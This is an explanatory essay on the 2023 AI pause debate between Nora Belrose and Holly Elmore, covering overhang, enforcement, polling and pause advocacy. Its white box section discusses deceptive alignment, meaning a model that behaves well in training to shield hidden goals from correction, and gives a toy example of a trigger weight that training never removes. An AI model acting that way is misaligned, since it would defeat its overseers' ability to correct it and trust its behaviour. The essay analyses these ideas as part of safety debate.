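# Nora Belrose and Holly Elmore on pausing AI

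## The 2023 debate and what each side meant by a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career, ran a series of essays on whether to temporarily stop building more powerful AI models. Nora Belrose argued against a pause, while Holly Elmore argued for asking the public to demand one.

Belrose was Head of Interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models. She studied what goes on inside trained AI systems and, according to her comments under her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), was also researching why neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Elmore came from outside the field, with a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and experience at a think tank. In a later interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she had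 read about AI risk for a decade but did no work on it until April 2023. By September she was organising for a pause on her own. She explained her campaign on the podcast The Filan Cabinet (2023) on 12 September, and on the 29th she brought about 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to protest against the company publishing language models for anyone to download. She later founded PauseAI US.

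### Training, alignment and the frontier

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and improve them with a procedure called gradient descent, rather than setting them by hand.

A toy network with one weight shows how it works. The network multiplies its input by the weight *w*. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6, so *w* ought to be 3, but it starts at 1 and the output is 2. Squaring the mistake gives an error of 16. Calculus then gives the slope of the error, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. The procedure moves the weight a small step against the slope:

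new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls from 16 to 5.76. The next round takes *w* to 2.28, and further rounds bring it close to 3. In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights together, and developers repeat the step until performance stops improving. Belrose is optimistic in large part because, as she points out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, developers can do this for any criterion they choose, while nobody can do anything like it to a brain.

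A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers later use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust the same weights so that the model's answers score well with human raters. No one at either stage writes out how the finished model will behave in every situation.

The problem of alignment is getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. Belrose takes her definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, who compares an aligned AI to a human assistant doing their best to carry out someone's wishes. Such an assistant can still make mistakes or fall for a con. She therefore counts a "jailbreak", in which users trick a chatbot into saying something harmful, as a failure of robustness rather than alignment. On this definition, she thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was already fairly well aligned. Several readers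 rejected this inference. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2023), reports that Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well towards the people who control it while having different goals. A chatbot would behave well in either case, so the two camps could look at the same model and disagree about whether it was aligned.

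A frontier model is at least as capable as any model yet built. Lawmakers would need something easier to measure than capability, and the usual substitute is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. One commenter under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Alexander found some agreement among the participants that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above a compute threshold, leave smaller ones alone or regulate them more lightly, and enforce the ban by tracking high-performance chips. Such a threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because training methods improve and the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

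### The open letter and the polls

The argument over a pause became public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue. The letter's footnotes list human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function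 research and eugenics as precedents for a society holding back a technology.

Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* a week later that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had collected 27,565 signatures.

Hardly anyone in the industry expected a halt, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, and critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. The linguist Emily Bender thought the letter exaggerated what language models could do. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that China would gain an advantage. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought that only governments could realistically stop every team, and that it would be terrible policy for them to do so. Ng's objection is the closest to the one Belrose made six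 months later, though she was concerned with catastrophic risk and he with innovation.

YouGov surveyed US adults in the week after the letter and found that 58 to 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and found 51% support. This was the turning point for Elmore. She told The Inside View that people in AI safety had long assumed the public would not understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy for raising it, but the polls showed wide support. A poll in late August again found 58% in favour, but the question was about the six-month pause requested in the letter, which was much milder than what Elmore was asking for by then.

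### The debate week

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the debate on 8 September. Eleven people had agreed to take part, two of them anonymously. They included David Manheim of the research group ALTER, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy and Quintin Pope of Oregon State University. Belrose's essay appeared on 16 September with the opening pieces by Manheim and Larsen. Elmore's, *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, followed on 20 September, and Alexander's summary appeared on the forum on 10 October. In the EA Forum's index of the debate, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, Belrose's essay has the most comments (167) and Elmore's has the highest reader score (263).

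Participants in the debate argued with each other less than its name suggests. "Most people posted their manifesto and went home," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, though he made an exception for the long argument under Belrose's essay, which Elmore joined. Belrose's essay opened by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. Elmore quoted that passage and replied that Belrose could have stopped there: "This is our crux." In their community, a crux is the point on which a disagreement depends. Elmore had not yet published her own essay, which is about whether and how to campaign for a pause, while Belrose's is about what would happen if a campaign succeeded.

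### Three different pauses

The authors also had different policies in mind. The pause proposed in the letter would last at least six months, with a programme of work to be done during that time. Companies would be asked to pause voluntarily, and governments would step in if they did not. Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend this proposal, although many of the participants had signed the letter. They had signed it as a compromise, to show support for something similar. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might not have delayed anything.

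Elmore means something much larger. In The Inside View she asks for an "indefinite global pause" on building AI beyond the level already reached, which in practice means stopping training runs that use significantly more resources than earlier ones. Ideally, she would like a treaty made through the United Nations, like the one on nuclear non-proliferation. The pause would last until people know how to proceed safely. She accepts that this may never happen, and says that after fifty years without progress, humanity might decide not to build the technology at all. She would still welcome weaker measures that slow things down, such as licences for AI hardware, but she seldom discusses them in public because listeners then think the compromise is what she wants.

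The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to Elmore's position. Its 2023 letter set the length of the pause in months, but its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose distinguishes an ideal pause from a realistic one. The ideal pause is a binding treaty among all governments with some potential to develop powerful AI. The realistic one is what existing governments would probably enact if campaigners succeeded. One or more Western countries would stop, while the rest of the world continued at a steady but somewhat slower pace. Chip research would continue everywhere, since chips have too many other uses for a ban to be politically easy, and the pause would probably end in a hasty or disorganized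 way. The last part of her essay, on the side effects of a pause, assumes the realistic version. The longer part before it, on alignment research and sudden jumps in capability, applies to any pause. She opposes a global pause too, because she thinks enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny, but she covers that argument in a few lines and refers readers to Barnett and Pope for the rest.

Manheim protested in the comments that this was a straw man. He wrote that nobody in the debate was proposing a temporary halt in a few countries, and that his own essay asked for monitoring and regulation first, as steps towards an international regime. Belrose answered that she had understood the proposal but did not believe it would lead to such a regime, and asked whether disagreeing about the likely effects made her argument a straw man. A forecast of what a campaign will produce is a legitimate objection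 to it, whatever the campaigners intend, but the objection depends on the forecast being right. If a global agreement turned out to be achievable, it would prevent the harms that come from other countries carrying on, such as researchers moving their work abroad and rivals catching up. Her other objections would remain. In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she ranked tyranny as the greatest harm of an enforced global pause. Second was the added risk of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden, large jump in AI capability that leaves little time to correct faults.

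### Alexander's five categories, and Elmore's objection

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sorted the positions into five groups.

| Category | What it asks for | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months or some other set time | Nobody |
| Surgical pause | Leading laboratories stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over rivals allows | An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory |
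| Regulatory pause | Frontier training waits until a regulator is ready to check new models for danger | Manheim, Larsen |
| Total stop | Frontier development ends for as long as governments can enforce it | Bensinger, with Elmore's essay resting on the same view |
| No pause | Progress continues at its current rate | Belrose |

The surgical pause is meant to reduce the harms of a simple pause through better timing. Alexander objected that during a simple pause chips would keep improving while training stood still, so AI would make one large jump when the pause ended instead of several small ones. This stored-up progress is known as an overhang. The more careful companies would also lose some of their lead. Alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models, so the best time to stop would be the last safe moment, and if the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for just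 under two years and still be first. Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when dangerous AI is near or how long the lead is. He reported that the plan's supporters suggest being very conservative with both estimates. He was ultimately willing to consider a surgical or a regulatory pause.

Elmore thinks this difficulty defeats the plan. She compares it to driving at a cliff and meaning to brake just before the edge, and calls the idea that anyone will know where the edge is "just so ridiculous". She argues in The Inside View that people who could tell at what point AI becomes dangerous would already have solved much of the safety problem. She also argues that governments act slowly, so campaigners have to start asking for a pause long before they need it. A pause that began at the last moment would leave no margin for error, because anyone who broke it with a modest amount of spare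 computing power might build a dangerous system. Her interviewer made the best case for waiting, which is that campaigning and alignment research were both far more productive in 2023 than in 2019 and might be more productive again in two years. She replied that trying to pick the moment "seems doomed" to her.

She also disputed Alexander's categories. In an email that he added to his notes, she wrote that he had taken the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one too much from the opponents. She said people like her mostly want one long pause. In that time, alignment research might succeed or effective regulation might arrive, and everyone would stay alive if alignment proved impossible. She told him that she belonged under "total stop" by his definitions, though she prefers the word "pause".

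Elmore's version also requires judgement. Someone would have to decide when it was safe to start again, with no agreed test for it, just as the surgical pause needs someone to decide when to stop. If governments stop too late under a surgical pause, they may already have let a dangerous system through. Waiting too long under Elmore's version would instead lose years of whatever good the technology would have done. Her preference makes sense if, as she thinks, the next models might be the dangerous ones. Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2%, and at those odds the benefits lost by waiting count for much more.

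## Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose starts from the common engineering observation that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try. Developers have to watch what an AI system does, work out what went wrong and correct it, a process she calls a feedback loop. She argues that a pause would weaken this loop while it lasted by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. When the pause ended, capability might jump too fast for anyone to keep up.

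### Alignment research during a pause

In 2023 Belrose thought alignment research was going well, largely because researchers had strong models to work on. RLHF had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants, and researchers were starting to use AI models to criticise and supervise other models. Critics sometimes dismiss such methods as advances in capability, since a model that follows instructions is also a better product. Belrose accepts the overlap and thinks it supports her view. If progress in alignment is almost inseparable from progress in capabilities, a government may be unable to stop capabilities research without stalling alignment research too.

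Her evidence comes from the last "pause", as she called the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. By her account, little of this work lasted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading centre for this theory, had admitted failure, and she called Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI must work out what a person wants while helping them, mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

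Rohin Shah, one of the researchers Belrose cited, disagreed with her reading of him, replying that he did not consider assistance games irrelevant and that Russell's research centre had done much of the early work on RLHF. Alex Turner, whom she also cited, told a reader that he did think them mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". In a later version of the essay, a guest post on another researcher's blog, Belrose wrote only that researchers were still pursuing assistance games and had not built them into modern systems to any great extent.

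Other readers questioned the comparison with the years before 2020. Very few people worked on alignment then, and they did not know what kind of AI they would have to align. In a pause beginning in 2023, a much larger field would have had GPT-4 to experiment on. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could provide enough material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. Another pointed out that capabilities would not advance either, so alignment would not fall further behind, and governments would have time to write rules.

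Belrose then narrowed her claim, writing that she did not literally expect a return to pure theory but did expect "considerably lower quality" from research cut off from new capabilities. That is easier to defend than predicting a winter, but it leaves open whether the field would lose overall. She does not estimate how much worse the research would be, and five years of somewhat worse research might still achieve more than one year of good research. The history before 2020 cannot provide an estimate of the drop in quality, because the size of the field and the models available to it changed together.

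### The white box argument

The benefit of a pause also depends on how hard alignment is, and Belrose thinks it is easier than her opponents believe. Her main reason is the access developers have to a neural network.

Belrose calls a neural network a white box because its developer can read every weight, record every number it computes and change any of them. She calls the human brain a black box. It has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and nobody can observe more than a small part of their activity. Scanners pick up blood flow or electrical activity over large regions, while implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents therefore have to shape a child from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and the child may do the opposite of what they intend.

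Several readers found the second label misleading. One compared a trained network to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Researchers spend months working out what small parts of a network do. The same commenter imagined someone walking past a dumpster that holds a suitcase full of money, which they could take at no cost, but only if they knew it was there. Belrose answered that developers don't need this understanding. Running gradient descent on a network costs almost nothing compared with brain surgery, and she thinks it is enough for "good-enough alignment". She described her own interpretability research as icing on the cake. Her argument therefore depends much more on developers' ability to change a network than on their ability to understand it.

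Belrose says that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. Suppose a model is secretly planning to kill people. Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight, including those that encode the plan. The plan does nothing to improve people's ratings of the model's answers. Among solutions that score well, gradient descent strongly favours the simplest, and a network is presumably simpler without the plan than with it. Training should therefore almost surely make the plan less likely.

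A toy network shows how much work the simplicity premise does. Suppose the network has two weights, *w* and *v*:

output = (*w* × input) + (*v* × trigger)

The trigger is 0 throughout training and becomes 1 only in some later situation. With squared error, the slope for *v* is 2 × (output − right answer) × trigger, which is zero in every round of training. Gradient descent has full access to *v*, but the zero slope leaves *v* unchanged, so whatever *v* would do later stays in place. Removing it takes some additional pressure towards simplicity. Developers can add such pressure by penalising large weights, which shrinks *v* a little at each step.

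People who worry about deceptive alignment also reject the premise that the plan brings no benefit in training. They argue that a model that understood it was being trained would behave well to protect its real goal from correction. Its planning would then earn high ratings, so gradient descent would not select against it. One of Belrose's defenders asked what in the training data would produce such a plan to begin with. Another commenter suggested that many tasks reward planning and gathering knowledge, and that a very capable planner might conclude that power is useful for almost anything.

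Belrose had written that a preference for simplicity seemed like good news for alignment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that essentially all his hope came from networks *not* having a true simplicity preference. He was measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. On that measure, a schemer might be very simple, because it needs one crude goal and the general ability to work out that pleasing its trainers serves that goal. Belrose said she meant that networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose output does not swing wildly as the input changes. She wrote that she would be "shocked" if this had anything to do with program length. Her definition is closer to what researchers can measure in real networks, but it doesn't settle what a model's motives are, since an honest model and a consistently deceptive one could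 both be smooth functions.

She also attacked what she called Hubinger's "counting arguments". They start from the premise that many goals would lead a model to behave well in training, but only a few match what its developers intended. If training selects among them more or less at random, the model will probably end up with a wrong one. Belrose objected that nothing justifies treating the selection as random. A commenter made the same point using grammar. Almost every possible setting of a network's weights produces gibberish, yet ChatGPT writes grammatical sentences because training searches for settings that work. The reply was that developers can check grammar directly, whereas a model with the intended goal and a schemer may give identical answers in every test.

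Belrose and Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, took up this objection in a later essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", and made the broader case for optimism in "AI Is Easy to Control". In later forum comments, Belrose predicted that future AIs would be much more aligned than humans, because people will have "dramatically more control" over them than over one another. She added that she and her co-author had not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals.

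Belrose also compares AI training to the brain's reward system, which directly adjusts the brain's circuits using fairly simple signals and reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Developers act as the reward system for an AI, with much more sophisticated signals. But the comparison is weakest for the systems that worry her opponents most, because human raters can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it, and this becomes harder as models outperform them. One reader also doubted that ordinary human decency was a high enough standard, because they would trust very few people with a thousand times normal human abilities.

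### Overhang

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help align the next one. She expects this gradual progress by default, because a model's performance improves more and more slowly as developers add computing power. She fears that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities instead.

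In the realistic pause that Belrose has in mind, chips would keep improving while training stood still. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the improvement over a pause would be:

improvement = 2^(years ÷ 2.5)

If hardware doubles in performance every 2.5 years, it would improve 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and all of that improvement would be available on the day the pause ended. During a six-month pause like the one in the open letter, it would improve only about 1.15-fold. Belrose's hardware argument is therefore weak against a short pause but much stronger against the long one that Elmore wants.

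Belrose thinks lifting the pause gradually would help, but only partly. If a government phased out a ten-year pause over five years, developers would have to absorb the 16-fold improvement in computing per dollar that built up during the pause, as well as the normal fourfold improvement of those five years. With this 64-fold rise, computing per dollar would in effect double every ten months instead of every thirty.

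Elmore worries more about training methods. In her essay for the debate, she wrote that if researchers kept improving them during a limit on computing, the next large training run might unexpectedly produce a superintelligence that nobody could control. She conceded that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, and in The Inside View she called it the most serious technical objection to one. Her emphasis is consistent with an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Matthew Barnett, another opponent of a long pause. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If that very uncertain rate held for ten years, better methods alone would yield a gain of about 10,000 times, compared with 16 times from chips.

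Elmore replies that neither rate would hold. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2024 podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she argues that manufacturers would not make and stockpile chips for customers who had stopped buying. Engineers would take other jobs, and AI companies might lose their funding. She still treats the objection as another reason to start a pause early, with a margin for error. Governments could also raise the limit on training compute on a schedule, an idea she credits to the researcher Jaime Sevilla, so that the accumulated progress would be released in small steps.

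Her point about demand is reasonable for the chips that companies buy to train frontier models. But a pause on training would still let people use existing models, which also requires chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes a shortage that came largely from customers running finished models. Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours, and four million developers a week were using OpenAI's coding assistant. Continued demand from such customers would give chip-makers a reason to keep improving their products.

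Historical precedents are hard to find. In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one commenter suggested the naval treaties between the world wars. After the limits lapsed in 1936, the United States built only 10 new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers, having learned in the meantime that carriers beat every other surface ship. This may be an example of delayed progress arriving all at once, but the Second World War would have caused a building boom with or without a treaty.

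Another forum commenter thought that most of the problem came from setting the limit too low. Suppose that, without a pause, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10³⁰ operations. A ceiling of 10²³, far below GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵, would be easy to evade and would lead to an enormous jump when it was lifted. A ceiling of 10²⁸ would still delay powerful AI, but developers would reach it gradually through better methods and by giving finished models more computing power, so nobody would need to lift the ceiling suddenly. The commenter suggested starting at about 10²⁶ and doubling the limit every year. This answers much of Belrose's overhang argument, but it depends on guessing how much computing dangerous AI requires, which the commenter admitted was very uncertain. A developer might also get around the limit by training a hundred specialised models just under it and connecting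 them, which prompted the suggestion that each company get only one such run a year.

### A partial pause and a global one

Belrose thinks that if campaigners persuaded the United States and some of its allies to pause, illegal laboratories would operate inside those countries and rent computing power abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. Safety researchers would need official approval for experiments in case the results made AI more capable, and she expects this to slow their work as drug regulation slows medicine.

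Belrose also expects a pause to harm relations between countries. Governments outside the pause would try to leap ahead, and those inside it would be tempted to stop them by force. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. As rivals caught up, political pressure to resume would grow. This competition is one reason she expects the pause to end hastily rather than carefully and gradually, which connects to her concern about overhang.

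She admits that some of these predictions are probably wrong. One reader thought they were inconsistent, because they required governments to take AI too lightly to restrict chips or stop companies relocating, yet seriously enough to risk war over it. Different countries might hold different attitudes, but the reader expected powerful states to impose theirs on smaller ones through economic and diplomatic pressure long before anyone went to war.

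Belrose also objects that a worldwide pause would risk permanent tyranny, because she assumes that enforcing it would take something like a global government. Barnett develops this argument in his essay. He considers a pause that has no fixed end and delays advanced AI by more than ten years, and he puts the chance of such a pause at between 10 and 50%. It could begin as a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.

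Barnett argues that such a pause would become harder to enforce every year. Any country that broke it could become extremely rich, much as tax havens profit by undercutting everyone else. Training would also get cheaper. By one estimate of the human brain's computing power, it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if governments raised the price of hardware tenfold, a decade of normal progress might cancel the increase. Governments would also have to police experiments and the publication of ideas to stop better training methods from spreading. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state, though he is uncertain and does not accuse campaigners of wanting one.

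A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied that governments and voters would almost certainly give up on the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. If so, the argument shows that an indefinite pause would fail, but with little added risk of tyranny. Manheim pointed to nuclear weapons, which governments have mostly contained without a world government. He also complained that Belrose lumped together arrangements as different as an international body with its own military powers and an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose thought the ordinary treaty had some chance of working, but that global governance would very likely be necessary.

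In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if a global pause actually worked. She put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2%, so on her estimates the pause would be the greater danger even if she had overestimated the risk of tyranny tenfold. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 40%, as one commenter did, might accept a 3 or 4% risk of tyranny to reduce it.

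### Why she calls her opposition disjunctive

Belrose added a note at the top of the essay because so many readers misunderstood how these arguments fit together. In it she calls her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that she has two separate reasons and either would be enough. She thinks a global pause is very unlikely to happen, so campaigners will get a partial one with all its side effects. She also thinks a global pause would be worse than none because of the risk of tyranny.

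The structure also explains her answer to Manheim's charge that she was attacking a straw man. Belrose replied that even if regulation came first, the delay would change nothing, because governments would still either pause with too few countries on board or back down. Manheim thought she was overlooking the lasting effects a failed effort can have. He credits the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, with a huge change even though it did not prevent war. He could not think of many treaty negotiations that had made things worse. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as cases in which countries gave up something useful. Neither technology offered a military advantage comparable to the one Belrose expects from AI.

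### What she supports instead

Belrose does favour some regulation. Asked by a reader about alternatives, she endorsed rules that take effect when a model shows dangerous capabilities in tests. She also backed "foom liability", economist Robin Hanson's proposal to hold developers liable for harms linked to a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities. She described both as targeted measures that would plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe without many side effects. She was open to American efforts to slow other countries down, depending on the details. She thought a general slowdown was harder to argue against than a moratorium, although overhang would still be a concern. She also favoured letting developers publish their models' weights, with some reservations about misuse, partly because spreading capability widely makes it less likely that one system will leap far ahead of the rest.

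Belrose's support for capability tests brings her closer to the regulatory pause than the title of her essay suggests. If a model failed such a test and its developer did not know how to make it safe, the rules might stop that developer from going further, possibly for years. But Belrose would let development continue until a test reveals a danger, while Elmore wants it to stop until developers can show that it is safe.

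## Elmore's case for public advocacy, and PauseAI US

Elmore wrote her essay for readers who already thought AI might be extremely dangerous, and she spent little of it arguing that point. She wanted them to take the issue to the public. She thought people in AI safety had relied almost entirely on what campaigners call the inside game, which means working within the institutions one wants to change, in this case by taking jobs at AI companies, advising officials and doing technical research. Hardly anyone in the field had tried the outside game, which means putting pressure on the same institutions through protests, petitions and calls from voters.

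She thought this had a historical reason. For years most people had dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so only quiet work among experts could succeed. ChatGPT changed that, and in August 2023 a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 76% of US adults worried about machine intelligence causing extinction and 82% wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately. Elmore concluded that the field was still using a strategy designed for a time when it couldn't reach the public.

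### How outside pressure helps insiders

Elmore modeled her advocacy on the animal welfare movement, where she had worked. The Humane League persuades food companies to make voluntary commitments on how they treat animals. Several people told her they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" than hold protests, and she pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also benefits from more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a factory farm at night, take animals out and film the conditions. Companies have more reason to sign an agreement with the Humane League when the alternative is dealing with groups like that. Groups can also treat the same company in opposite ways. The Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson Foods' investment in a clean-meat start-up while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson on social media.

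Her example in AI was ARC, a research organisation that needed companies' permission to test their models for dangerous abilities. She argued that if voters were angry enough, the companies might beg ARC to evaluate their models, and politicians would find it easier to resist industry lobbyists.

The comparison works better for tests and safety rules than for a pause. A meat company can improve its barns and go on selling meat, but a company that exists to build more powerful AI can't agree to stop without giving up its main purpose. Elmore doesn't expect companies to do that voluntarily, so her campaign ultimately targets governments.

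She also argued that public pressure could be useful even if it led only to more paperwork. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US agencies must write down the likely effects of certain construction projects before work begins. By the estimates she cites, agencies spend $1 billion a year on these assessments and take 3.4 years on average to finish one. Elmore sees this delay as a benefit, though economists usually count it as a drawback of regulation. Some experts thought AI might become catastrophic within five years, so a few more years would be "a godsend". But the delay would be much less useful if only one country required the assessments, because a training run, unlike a highway, can be moved to another country while an agency writes its assessment.

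Her evidence that campaigns work comes from the abolition of slavery in the United States, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol. She admits that causes are hard to prove in such cases. All three campaigns also won, and a fair estimate of the odds would have to include campaigns that failed. She answers that the stakes are so high, and so few people were campaigning, that even a small chance of changing the outcome would justify the effort.

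### Why she chose "pause"

Elmore wanted a message that would do little harm if people only half understood it. She rejected "Align AI" because alignment is subtle, and someone who misunderstood it might support a plan that makes AI more powerful. "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. "Pause AI" is short, and she thought it hard to misread in a dangerous way. It also covers every harm people worry about, from lost jobs and misinformation to weapons and extinction, since a pause would at least keep them all from getting worse.

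Her deeper reason was that the word changes the starting point of the debate. When people assume AI will keep advancing, a pause looks like a loss, and people dislike losses. If they assume nobody should build such systems yet, developers have to explain why they should be allowed to. Elmore wants companies to have to prove their product is safe. She expects this shift to help weaker measures too, because a licensing scheme looks moderate beside a demand to stop.

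In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), the forum user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had attended the Meta protest. Miles thought people could take the slogan as a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that might save many lives. Elmore replied that she did mean both development and deployment, "I think", but her essay had defined a pause as a moratorium on *developing* frontier models. The difference matters because a voter who would happily forgo next year's model might object to losing the one they use at work. Elmore argues that a slogan gives a direction and that most versions of a pause would be good.

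Miles also disliked combining so many harms in one message. He was optimistic about nearly all technology and thought a machine pursuing its own goals was a different kind of problem. He said that if a campaigner makes three arguments, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore agreed this was a risk in a debate but doubted it weakened a public campaign, where people can support the same demand for different reasons.

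Elmore considered a pause feasible because only a few organisations could train frontier models, all of them needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips. Governments would therefore have few places to watch. This was still broadly true three years later, when Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, estimated that a few thousand experts were able to pursue superintelligence and that the necessary machines cost tens of billions of dollars.

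Elmore warned in 2023 that these chokepoints might disappear, which was one of her reasons for starting early. She also expected people to grow attached to AI and become less willing to stop, even if the danger became clearer. Some of her colleagues preferred to wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everyone. Elmore was not counting on such an accident being survivable. She also told The Inside View that lasting movements rarely arise by themselves after a disaster, because somebody has to have organised people beforehand.

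### What the polls measure

The polls that brought Elmore into the field in 2023 had found majority support for a pause, and public unease was still widespread in autumn 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

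Elmore now says that 60 to 80% of the public support her organisation's platform, depending on the question. The choice of question matters a great deal, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want safety tests, help for displaced workers or fewer data centres, none of which requires a halt. To measure support for Elmore's own policy, a pollster would have to describe a worldwide halt with no end date and mention what people might give up for it, such as new medicines. The existing answers do show that a politician who proposed slowing AI down would start with a sympathetic audience.

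The polls are weaker evidence of how much people care. Wiblin thinks that large majorities want more careful development, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. The November 2026 midterms gave some evidence that this was changing. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. However, the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and a person can oppose a noisy data centre near their home without having any opinion on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2025 survey by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's AI worries in every demographic group. "Pause AI" is popular because it appeals to people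 with many different worries, so its popularity makes public support for Elmore's main concern look stronger than it is.

### Objections to campaigning

Many insiders feared that protesters would embarrass them and make AI companies less willing to cooperate. Elmore replied that this was a reasonable fear when the field was tiny, but that AI risk had become too large a subject for one group's behaviour to define it. In her experience, radical vegans make moderate ones look more reasonable. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives some evidence for this effect in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to campaign for home insulation, and although the public disliked the group, more moderate organisations then gained ground on the issue. Rogers adds that violence can taint a whole movement.

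The Center for AI Safety hired the campaigner John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Campaigners' statements do sometimes harm insiders, though the damage in this case was limited.

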